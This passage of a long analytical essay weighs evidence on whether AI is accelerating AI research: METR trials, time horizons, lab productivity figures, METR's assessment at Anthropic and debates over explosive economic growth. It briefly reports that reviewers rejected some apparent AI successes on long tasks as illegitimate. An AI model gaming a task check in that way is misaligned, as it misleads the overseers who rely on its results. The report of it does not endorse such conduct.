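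By then AI had become too useful for the design to work. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the developers and tasks that stood to gain the most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

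METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, but that the data were very weak evidence of how much larger. The refusals show that developers had come to value AI highly, but not how much faster it made them, since developers in the first trial also thought well of tools that were slowing them down. METR has considered assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI, but developers who won't give up AI for half of their tasks are even less likely to give it up for all of them.

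### Time horizons

Another approach is to test the AI on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the best-known measure of this kind. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It then gives each task to an AI agent six times and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

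p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the probability that the AI succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, and k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The number h is the time horizon. When t equals h, p is one half, so a model with a horizon of 12 hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. The AI itself usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person would.

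METR put the horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimates that horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023, with an interval from 104 to 158 days. At that pace, they grow about sevenfold a year.

METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than its individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but the individual horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

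However, equal steps on METR's chart are not equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 with only a modest improvement, whereas the same tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes much more. This is the problem of scale that Chalmers raised about intelligence, so a steady doubling of horizons does not by itself show steady progress in ability.

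METR has also been running out of hard tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the task collection as nearly saturated at the start of the year, and METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of apparent successes as illegitimate.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) describes METR's attempt to fix this by adding much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse where a computer cannot check the answer. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. The models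 were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Most of METR's earlier tasks left this kind of work out. They were self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer, rather than someone who knows the project, could do in two hours. Passing an automatic test can also be easier than doing acceptable work. In a study in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of several software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

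AI research contains both kinds of task. A computer can check whether new training code runs faster, but not whether a research idea deserves a month of experiments. Long horizons are therefore good evidence that AI can automate much of a laboratory's engineering, but poor evidence that it can direct the research.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's own figures

Real tasks inside AI companies include complications that benchmarks leave out. In November 2026 OpenAI published data on how well AI does the research tasks its staff need done, and Google has begun to release similar figures.

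Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used these data to criticise forecasts that extend METR's trend. Estimates of the 80 per cent horizon (the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time) based on METR's chart were 33 times as long as the figure from inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as a similar one from Google. His calculations imply that the horizon for real work is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict.

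Naam's comparison is a strong objection to the belief that a model with a 12-hour horizon can reliably do 12 hours of research, which METR also warns against. It is a weaker measure of how much AI helps. If a fifth of the tasks that researchers hand over are impossible as described, even a perfect model would only just meet an 80 per cent standard. Researchers also tend to try harder tasks as their tools improve, which holds the success rate down. A model that fails half the time can still save a lot of work if its mistakes are easy to spot.

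Anthropic has published more dramatic numbers. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude now writes more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic adds to its software. In May 2026 Claude succeeded on 76 per cent of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic's engineers have presumably already removed most of the waste from the code they use, so this result doesn't mean the company can train its models 52 times as fast.

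By the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in the years before AI agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines and ignores quality. Kwa tried to work out what the number implies. In his simplest model, a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else the researcher does, such as thinking and planning experiments. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and the other half has not sped up, then

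uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Kwa's estimate of the uplift stays close to 3 whether code is a good or a poor substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved their time away from coding, so AI must have made coding more than 20 times as fast to produce eight times the code. That frees much of their time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend nearly all their time on it, and AI need only have made coding about four times as fast.

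Kwa's result is more sensitive to the quality of the code. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is padded to a similar degree, the uplift falls to about 2. People also use AI to write programs that they would never have bothered with before. METR (2026) separates "speed" uplift from "value" uplift for this reason. Someone who uses AI to build ten charts in an hour may be working much faster without learning much more than they would have from one chart. Kwa's best guess was an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though some of his colleagues disagree.

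Staff surveys produce higher numbers. In March 2026 the median respondent at Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in output. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, explains that, taken literally, such a claim would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all its AI tools if each technical employee could do four hours' work in every hour. Redwood thought this very unlikely. METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic survey from earlier in the year for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. In one case Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

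None of these figures measures how fast AI itself is improving, because a laboratory whose staff all work 2.5 times as fast still has the same number of chips for experiments. Kwa cites a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speedup in research equals the labour uplift raised to the power 0.55. An uplift of 2.8 would then make research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its speed would require an uplift of 3.5.

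### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR's staff access to internal data, which let them look for that overall effect. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked there for eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 employees and examining benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and records of AI use. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the results.

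The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

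Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores implied, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

People have also disagreed about whether the scores show faster progress or a single leap. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, and no change in the trend. But METR's scores for unreleased models kept rising quickly after the jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, another blogger, dprkay (2026), replotted the data and found that a jump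 together with a 1.63-fold increase in pace fits them quite well, which would still be an acceleration, though a smaller one.

All these estimates assume that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Nobody knows whether it does, and METR notes that Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum score on more and more of the benchmarks.

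METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, and thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. If we apply the 80 per cent to the increase in pace, AI alone has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast on the main estimate, and about 1.3 times as fast on the estimate that includes other developers.

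Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure. Anthropic had the right to remove any information not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. Publishing it would not necessarily settle the matter, since METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

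METR took no payment for the work, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had cancelled a planned check on how it divides computing power between safety work and making its models more capable. These disclosures make METR's judgement easier to trust, but readers still need evidence for it.

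Anthropic had reasons both to overstate and to understate the speedup. It recently sold shares to the public, and investors like fast progress, but its safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI helped much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In a public document in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning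 threshold.

The assessment is still the best public evidence that AI is making AI progress faster. It comes from people who saw far more than outsiders can, and even the lower estimate of 1.4 suggests a noticeable change. But people still made the main decisions, and AI helped them work faster. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers saw "signs of life".

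### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

The day after METR published its assessment, Ajeya Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a doubling of the overall pace implies a much larger uplift for the researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the parts that Anthropic removed. Her argument has four steps, and each needs an assumption.

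She starts from the claim that AI has doubled the pace of progress. This assumes that the index measures progress correctly and that AI caused nearly all of the speed-up.

Cotra next divides progress into two parts, growth in training computing power (c) and improvement in software (s). If total progress doubles while c stays the same, software must improve 2 + c/s times as fast. This factor is 3 if the two parts previously contributed equally, and 2.5 if software contributed twice as much as computing power. To allow for some uncertainty, she uses a range of 2 to 3.

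She then asks how much more labour it would take to speed up software progress that much. She assumes that labour and chips for experiments matter equally, so the speed of software progress rises with the square root of labour. A threefold speed-up would then require nine times the labour, and a twofold one would require four times. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, they would require about 7.4 and 3.5 times the labour.

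The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A company that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster, so its researchers need more and more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra guesses that after some months at that pace, the uplift must have reached about 10. She compares this to a bubble in which a researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is different from each researcher having the output of a team of ten.

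Most of this argument is sound, but squaring the speed-up magnifies any error in the starting figure. The table shows the effect of changing only that figure, before the final step. It assumes that software used to account for half of all progress.

| How much faster AI makes overall progress | Speed-up in software | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 1.8 times (80 per cent of a doubling) | 2.6 times | 6.8 times |
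| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.3 times (80 per cent of the rise to 1.4) | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |

The two lower rows, which are based on METR's estimate for all developers, are close to what Kwa inferred from Anthropic's code. His estimate covers an earlier period and excludes help with tasks other than coding, so the true uplift in October could well have been higher.

Cotra notes that an uplift of 10 is close to what Anthropic's staff report informally, that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. This adds little evidence, given how badly developers judged their own speed in 2025. Also, if even a tenth of a researcher's necessary work stays at its old speed, the uplift cannot exceed 10, however fast the rest becomes. A tenfold uplift is therefore hard to reconcile with models that could not design one useful test for METR, unless researchers have found ways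 to do without much of their slower work. An uplift of 3 or more at Anthropic seems credible. An uplift of 10 is possible, but there is little public evidence for it.

### Counting discoveries

One way to avoid the problems with lines of code and opinions is to count what research produces. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, an August 2026 note by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR, takes this approach. According to METR's *Notes*, it examines public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models have raised the rate of discovery. Such a count needs a stable definition of a discovery and a reliable rate from the years before AI. Security researchers find it hard to supply either, because the number of flaws they report depends on how hard they look and how much software there is.

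Mathematics is a better case because its famous open problems were on record long before AI could attempt them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician at Anthropic found with Claude shows that AI can contribute to the most difficult research, but the rate of discovery can't be measured from one proof.

Even a sharp rise in the number of solved problems would be a poor guide to the future. Any list of famous problems is fixed and built up over decades, so a new method may quickly solve the ones within its reach and then stall on the rest.

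### Why a faster pace may not sustain itself

Most of these measurements, including the developer trials, time horizons, the companies' own figures and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, concern the automation step, or how much of the work AI can do. Together they are strong evidence that the share is large and rising quickly. They are less clear about research judgement, which may be the last part to be automated. Only METR's assessment of Anthropic bears directly on the feedback step, because it compares the speed at which AI improves with the help AI provides.

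In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies how an intelligence explosion might unfold, separates two conclusions that people drew from the assessment. He thinks it strongly supports the view that AI will soon automate AI research, but is only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating without more chips. To explain the difference, he breaks the feedback loop into three links.

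The first link is that better models provide more research labour. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he used to, because a moderate improvement in Anthropic's models seems to have greatly increased the company's effective labour.

That labour then has to produce more research without any faster growth in the supply of chips. A doubled pace is a problem for economists who expected a chip shortage to cancel out nearly all the benefit of extra labour. A shortage could still start to matter later, which Davidson always thought more plausible. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. This supports the case for a singularity, but Anthropic removed the supporting details, among others.

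Finally, more research has to produce better models. Davidson raises his estimate of this link only slightly. Some recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which for a time made large gains unusually easy to find. If AI contributed less to the acceleration than METR thinks, this kind of luck should explain more of it, and it may not last.

The loop can sustain itself only if all three links together are strong enough without extra chips, which in the standard model means r is above 1. Anthropic's results cannot show whether they are, because its supply of chips was not fixed. Kwa estimates that computing power is growing about threefold a year. That growth did not cause the change of pace, but it still accounts for part of the progress, and without it the loop might fade.

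METR's estimate compares the average speed of progress before and after October 2025. A company that got a single lasting boost from AI tools could show the same result as one whose progress sped up every month, and a year of scores is too short to tell them apart. If AI doubled the speed of research in 2026 but was no more helpful in 2027, progress would be faster than before but not accelerating. It would gradually slow because ideas keep getting harder to find.

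If Cotra's fourth step is right, and researchers need ever more help to stay at the new pace, Anthropic's pace should start to drop as soon as its models stop becoming more useful to the people who build them. If the pace instead rises to three or four times the old rate as automation advances, while the supply of chips grows no faster than it does now, the case for a self-sustaining loop will be much stronger. Davidson thinks the outcome "still could go either way". Even if the loop cannot sustain itself, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, and he doubts that society could cope with that.

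## Economic history and the speed at which technology changes society

Most of the economy is outside the AI companies. Even if research inside them ran ten times as fast, hospitals, builders and tax offices would still have to find uses for the results, pay for them and get permission to use them. The transformation step is a claim about how long that takes.

### What explosive growth would mean

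In *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?*, Pethokoukis (2026) defines the singularity as economic growth so rapid that the intuitions of standard economics begin to fail. Researchers often call this explosive growth and set the threshold at 30 per cent a year. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year, close to the world's current rate, doubles in about 23 years, while one growing at 30 per cent doubles in under three.

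Several people in the AI industry have forecast economic growth well above any rate recorded in a rich country. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) quotes three of them. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says AI could raise growth to about 10 to 15 per cent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, has written that growth could reach 30 per cent a year or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 per cent a year.

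| Growth per year | Output doubles in | Size after 15 years | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 times | Recent US growth |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times | Within Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5% |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 times | Amodei, low end |
| 15% | 5 years | 8.1 times | Amodei, high end |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | Aschenbrenner |
| 100% | 1 year | About 33,000 times | Douglas, as Moll and Imas read him |

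All but the first two rows show double-digit growth or more, yet they describe very different worlds. Moll and Imas therefore suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Someone who answers "twice as rich" may think the prediction is bold, but it implies growth of only 4.7 per cent a year.

Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, but they think annual economic growth above 10 per cent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They have bet that growth in US output per person will stay below 15 per cent in every year through 2033. They could win the bet even if their article is wrong, for example if growth ran at 12 per cent for several years.

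### A million years of acceleration

The main historical argument for explosive growth is that growth has sped up enormously before. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer compared estimates of world population going back a million years. He found that for most of that time, the population grew faster as it got larger.

Kremer explained this with two assumptions. Each person is equally likely to invent something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists, so technology improves faster in a larger population. And before modern times, better technology led to more people rather than richer ones, because families grew until they had used up the extra food. Together these give

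dP/dt = kP²

where P is population and k is a constant. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the curve is hyperbolic, like Bostrom's.

He also found a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest by the time Europeans reconnected them, and the smallest least. The regions did rank in that order, but with so few of them, the ranking could have other causes, such as which crops and animals each one had.

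Kremer's pattern stopped holding in the twentieth century. As people became richer, they had fewer children, so more output no longer led to more inventors. World population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen by more than half.

Tom Davidson's report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), starts from this break. If AI can do the work of people, a richer economy can build more AI workers, much as richer farming societies raised more children. Those workers produce more ideas and output, which pay for still more AI workers. Davidson concluded that growth above 30 per cent a year was plausible this century.

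He also described three ways to interpret the same record. Some people look at the past 10,000 years, see that growth has sped up, and may expect it to do so again. Others look at the past 150 years, when output per person in the leading economies grew at a steady 2 per cent or so a year, even as electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers arrived. Still others may think that nobody understands growth well enough to extend either pattern. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that such differences in what people believed before they thought about AI may be why the two professions still disagree.

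The long record is weaker evidence than it looks. Population figures for most of the past million years are educated guesses, and a single large acceleration around the Industrial Revolution could produce much the same curve as a smooth, continuous one. But Kremer and Davidson offer a mechanism that gives a reason why the past 150 years might be a poor guide to the future. This is enough to make explosive growth plausible, but it is very little help in predicting when such growth would begin.

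China's economy grew by about 10 per cent a year for three decades, which shows that factories, roads and cities can multiply at the low end of Amodei's range. But China was catching up, using technology that other countries had already invented and tested. No country at the technological frontier has sustained growth close to that rate.

### Amodei's compressed century

The best-known picture of a fast transformation is Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He predicted a "compressed 21st century", in which AI achieves in five to ten years the progress in biology and medicine that would take human researchers 50 to 100. His argument is mostly about biology, though people often quote it as a forecast about technology in general. He thinks that a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, have driven most of the progress in biology, and that AI could make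 such discoveries at least ten times as often.

"Machines of Loving Grace" is less naive about obstacles than its critics sometimes suggest. Amodei lists several that intelligence cannot simply overcome, including the time cells and animals take to grow, missing data, and laws that protect people from risky experiments. He expects AI to find ways around some of them eventually.

Clinical trials are the hardest case for Amodei's argument. If a treatment takes ten years to get from discovery to patients, one that AI discovers in the eighth year of the compressed century arrives in the eighteenth. Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so doctors need many patients and a long time to detect any benefit. Covid-19 vaccines support him, since regulators authorised the first ones within a year of the virus's discovery. But those vaccines had ample funding,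 and the disease was infecting so many people that trials produced results quickly. Researchers testing a drug to prevent dementia would still have to wait for participants to age.

So a tenfold speedup in discovery seems easier to defend than a tenfold speedup in medicine. Amodei has also not given a comparable explanation of how housing, transport or government would keep up.

### What would have to hold

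Moll and Imas accept that standard growth theory does not rule out explosive growth. In a textbook model, growth slows when a country adds machines without adding workers, because each new machine has fewer people to run it. Automation removes that limit if machines can do the work, because a country can then keep adding both machines and the labour to run them.

They argue that the real economy would have to meet five conditions for this to happen:

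- AI automates work quickly and in every sector.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI makes, not on goods that need scarce land, messy manual work or a human being at the other end.
- Somebody can afford the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- Cyberattacks by or with AI do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research so thoroughly that technology itself improves explosively.

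This list invites the mistake that Yudkowsky warned about, because a shortfall in one condition would usually slow growth and not cancel it. A calculation shows how much the first two matter. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's in-house institute, assume that different kinds of work can only partly replace one another. When AI makes one kind cheap, people spend a smaller share of their money on it and a larger share on everything else. If we leave capital aside, the paper's equations imply that making a share *a* of all work free would multiply output by

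1 / (1 − a)²

provided that every displaced worker moved into the work that remained. If AI did half of all the work in the economy at no cost, output would be four times as large. Spread over 15 years, that is growth of just under 10 per cent a year. To sustain 30 per cent a year for 15 years, AI would have to take over about 86 per cent of all work.

Growth of 5 or even 10 per cent could therefore come from AI that works only on computers. Explosive growth requires automating most physical work as well, so robots matter much more to the transformation step than to the two before it. Korinek and colleagues leave robots out, which is largely why they stop their projections in 2030.

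### Electricity and the cost of reorganising

Technologies that changed the whole economy have usually taken decades to do so. The economic historian Paul David showed that electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor, kept the shafts and belts, and gained little.

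The large gains came when firms gave each machine its own motor and laid out the building around the flow of production. That required new buildings, different training and hiring, and more freedom for workers to make decisions. Firms had to learn by trial and error what worked. Computers followed a similar course. The economist Robert Solow complained in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and US productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s.

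Unlike electric motors, AI that was as good as a skilled employee could help to reorganise the firm that adopted it. The firm might even need little reorganisation if it could treat the AI as a new remote employee. Moll and Imas reject that comparison with new workers. Much of the disagreement about speed is about whether the comparison holds, and the history of electricity cannot settle it, because no earlier technology could have done what believers expect of AI.

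### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case for a slow transformation. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they use "invention" for the development of AI methods, such as language models, and "innovation" for the development of products that use those methods. Adoption is people's decision to use the products. Diffusion is the wider process by which adoption spreads, and it may require changes to firms, habits and laws. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, building a new language model is invention, turning it into a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms everywhere to use the tool is diffusion.

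Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage has its own speed limit, so faster progress in methods doesn't bring equally fast change in society. They predict that the large economic effects will take decades, even if progress in methods speeds up without limit. This prediction therefore concerns the transformation step, and an intelligence explosion would not refute it.

The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had done well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect an infection. A more capable AI might not make that mistake, but hospitals would still need time to find out what other mistakes it made.

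"AI as Normal Technology" also points out that a technology can reach everyone at once and still change little. In August 2024, 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Personal computers spread more slowly, reaching only 20 per cent of adults within three years of going on sale, but they cost far more than a free chatbot, and people may have spent more time using them. The generative AI figures are over two years old, and the models have improved enormously since, but having a tool is still different from relying on it.

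Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) conceded in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a restatement of their position, that they should have said more about recursive self-improvement. They do not think it will lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove obstacles that lie outside the AI. Air traffic control, for instance, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay. They also said that AI developers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. METR's later findings at Anthropic make that remark look doubtful, but the pair's economic argument does not depend on it.

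It is harder to say what would prove the guide's view wrong. The guide says that a breakthrough in AI should not make anyone more sceptical of this view, just as a disappointing model should not make anyone less sceptical. It describes its central claim, that AI affects society only through a long chain of causes, as very weak and almost a tautology. Nobody could refute such a claim, and a believer in the singularity could accept it while expecting each link to take weeks.

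Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's other claims can be tested. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also plan to turn their public tests of AI agents into a warning system for when agents become able to transform whole fields of work. They say that if agents passed those thresholds, their view that other barriers will hold would be much harder to defend. That view would be refuted if a field where mistakes cause serious harm, such as medicine or law, handed most of its work to AI within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that if they are wrong, they will probably be "wrong wholesale".

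The word "normal" makes the dispute seem larger than it is. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a forum post, objects that the word doesn't fit, because Narayanan himself expects AI to automate a large part of human work. In July 2026 more than 200 economists, executives and researchers, including Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Daron Acemoglu, signed an open letter warning that AI could drive an economic change "larger than the Industrial Revolution", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). That comparison is about size, and a large change can still be gradual. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* observes that the Industrial Revolution was slow enough for a graph of British output over the period to show a smooth curve with no obvious break.

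### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that would appear in official statistics well before a growth explosion. He reasoned that information technology could come to dominate growth only if it could replace other things people buy or use. Suppose the price of computing halves. If people then buy more than twice as much, computing's share of spending rises, and its rapid progress adds more to the growth of the whole economy. If they buy less than that, its share shrinks and the slower sectors hold growth back.

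He applied similar tests to production. As machines replace workers, the share of income going to owners of capital should rise towards 100 per cent, and productivity should grow faster every year. Most of the tests came out negative. Capital's share had been rising, but so slowly that an economic singularity would still be many decades away.

Nordhaus's data predate the current generation of AI, so his results are no longer a good reason to dismiss a singularity. His test is still useful, though. In the most extreme of three scenarios that Korinek and colleagues describe, labour's share of US income falls from 60 per cent today to 45 per cent in 2030, and the test would detect that change immediately.

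### What current figures can and cannot decide

Those three scenarios show why the figures for 2026 fit almost any view. The first column below shows how much of the economy's work AI does by 2030, and the next two show the effect on output and jobs, as reported in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). The comparisons in the last column come from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

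| Scenario | Tasks AI does | Output, compared with no AI | Unemployment | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% higher | Little change | The internet |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% higher | 4.6% | More than the internet or the railway |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | 32% higher | Nearly 12% | Nothing before it |

In the extreme scenario, the economy is growing by 15 per cent a year by 2030, but almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. Korinek and colleagues write that AI has so far had a fairly muted effect on US jobs, even though its use has grown rapidly. They say one would expect this both in the modest scenario and at the very beginning of the extreme one. They give no probabilities for any of the three scenarios.

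The model may also understate how fast growth could be. It leaves out some of the ways in which automated research could speed up further automation, so it cannot produce a singularity with any inputs. The 15 per cent growth in the extreme scenario comes mostly from the assumption that AI's abilities and use spread very fast, and only a little of it comes from new discoveries.

Another reason employment is a poor early signal is that AI could change a profession a great deal before the number of jobs changed at all. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better than they could. AI did become good at reading many scans, but Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic has kept hiring radiologists. Radiologists do much more than read scans, and cheaper scans may lead doctors to order more of them.

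The rapid growth of AI companies' revenue seems to be evidence of faster change. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that the company's annualized revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Few companies have grown so fast. But $20 billion is less than a tenth of 1 per cent of US output, and even if it tripled three more times it would be less than 2 per cent. Revenue would look the same at this stage whether the boom was about to fade or a transformation was beginning. Revenue also measures what customers pay, which may be much more or much less than what they gain.

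Driverless cars have a longer record, which shows that technical ability, legal permission and public use can advance at different speeds. In 2005 a car from Stanford University drove itself along a 132-mile desert course. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public 15 years later, in the suburbs of Phoenix. Legal permission then changed abruptly. In August 2023 California allowed Waymo and its rival Cruise to charge for rides in San Francisco at any hour, and in October it suspended Cruise's permits after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. Use has grown more gradually, because each new city needs vehicles, depots and staff. People still drive themselves on the great majority of trips.

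Narayanan and Kapoor treat the 20-year development of self-driving cars as typical of work in which mistakes are dangerous. Unlike a chess program, a self-driving car has to learn partly on real roads, and its makers can expand trials only as fast as safety allows. Believers in a singularity can reply that for most of those 20 years the cars weren't good enough, so better AI would have shortened the wait. Both explanations are partly true. We could separate them by finding a dangerous task that AI clearly did better than people from the start, and measuring how long it then took for AI to be permitted and used.

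Figures from the next few years should be more informative. If AI is doing at least a tenth of paid work by 2029 and labour's share of income is falling fast, the slow view will be hard to defend. If AI companies by then have systems that outperform people at nearly everything done on a computer, but output is still growing at 2 or 3 per cent a year, the transformation step will look much weaker than the other two.

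### Does it matter whether there is an explosion?

Smith doubts that the safety debate should centre on an intelligence explosion, because AI that improves quickly but steadily may matter just as much.

Smith is right about threats that need only one malicious user, such as AI that can design a new virus, because nobody has to wait for hospitals or law firms to reorganise. Suppose that ability is ten doublings away. If AI doubles in ability every six months, the danger arrives in five years. If progress becomes ten times as fast, it arrives in six months. The danger is the same in both cases, so a government that prepared only for an explosion would be badly exposed if steady progress produced the same system a few years later.

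The sceptics' view of the economy also strengthens his argument. If firms and institutions take 30 years to absorb a powerful AI, it makes little difference to most workers whether inventing it took six months or five years.

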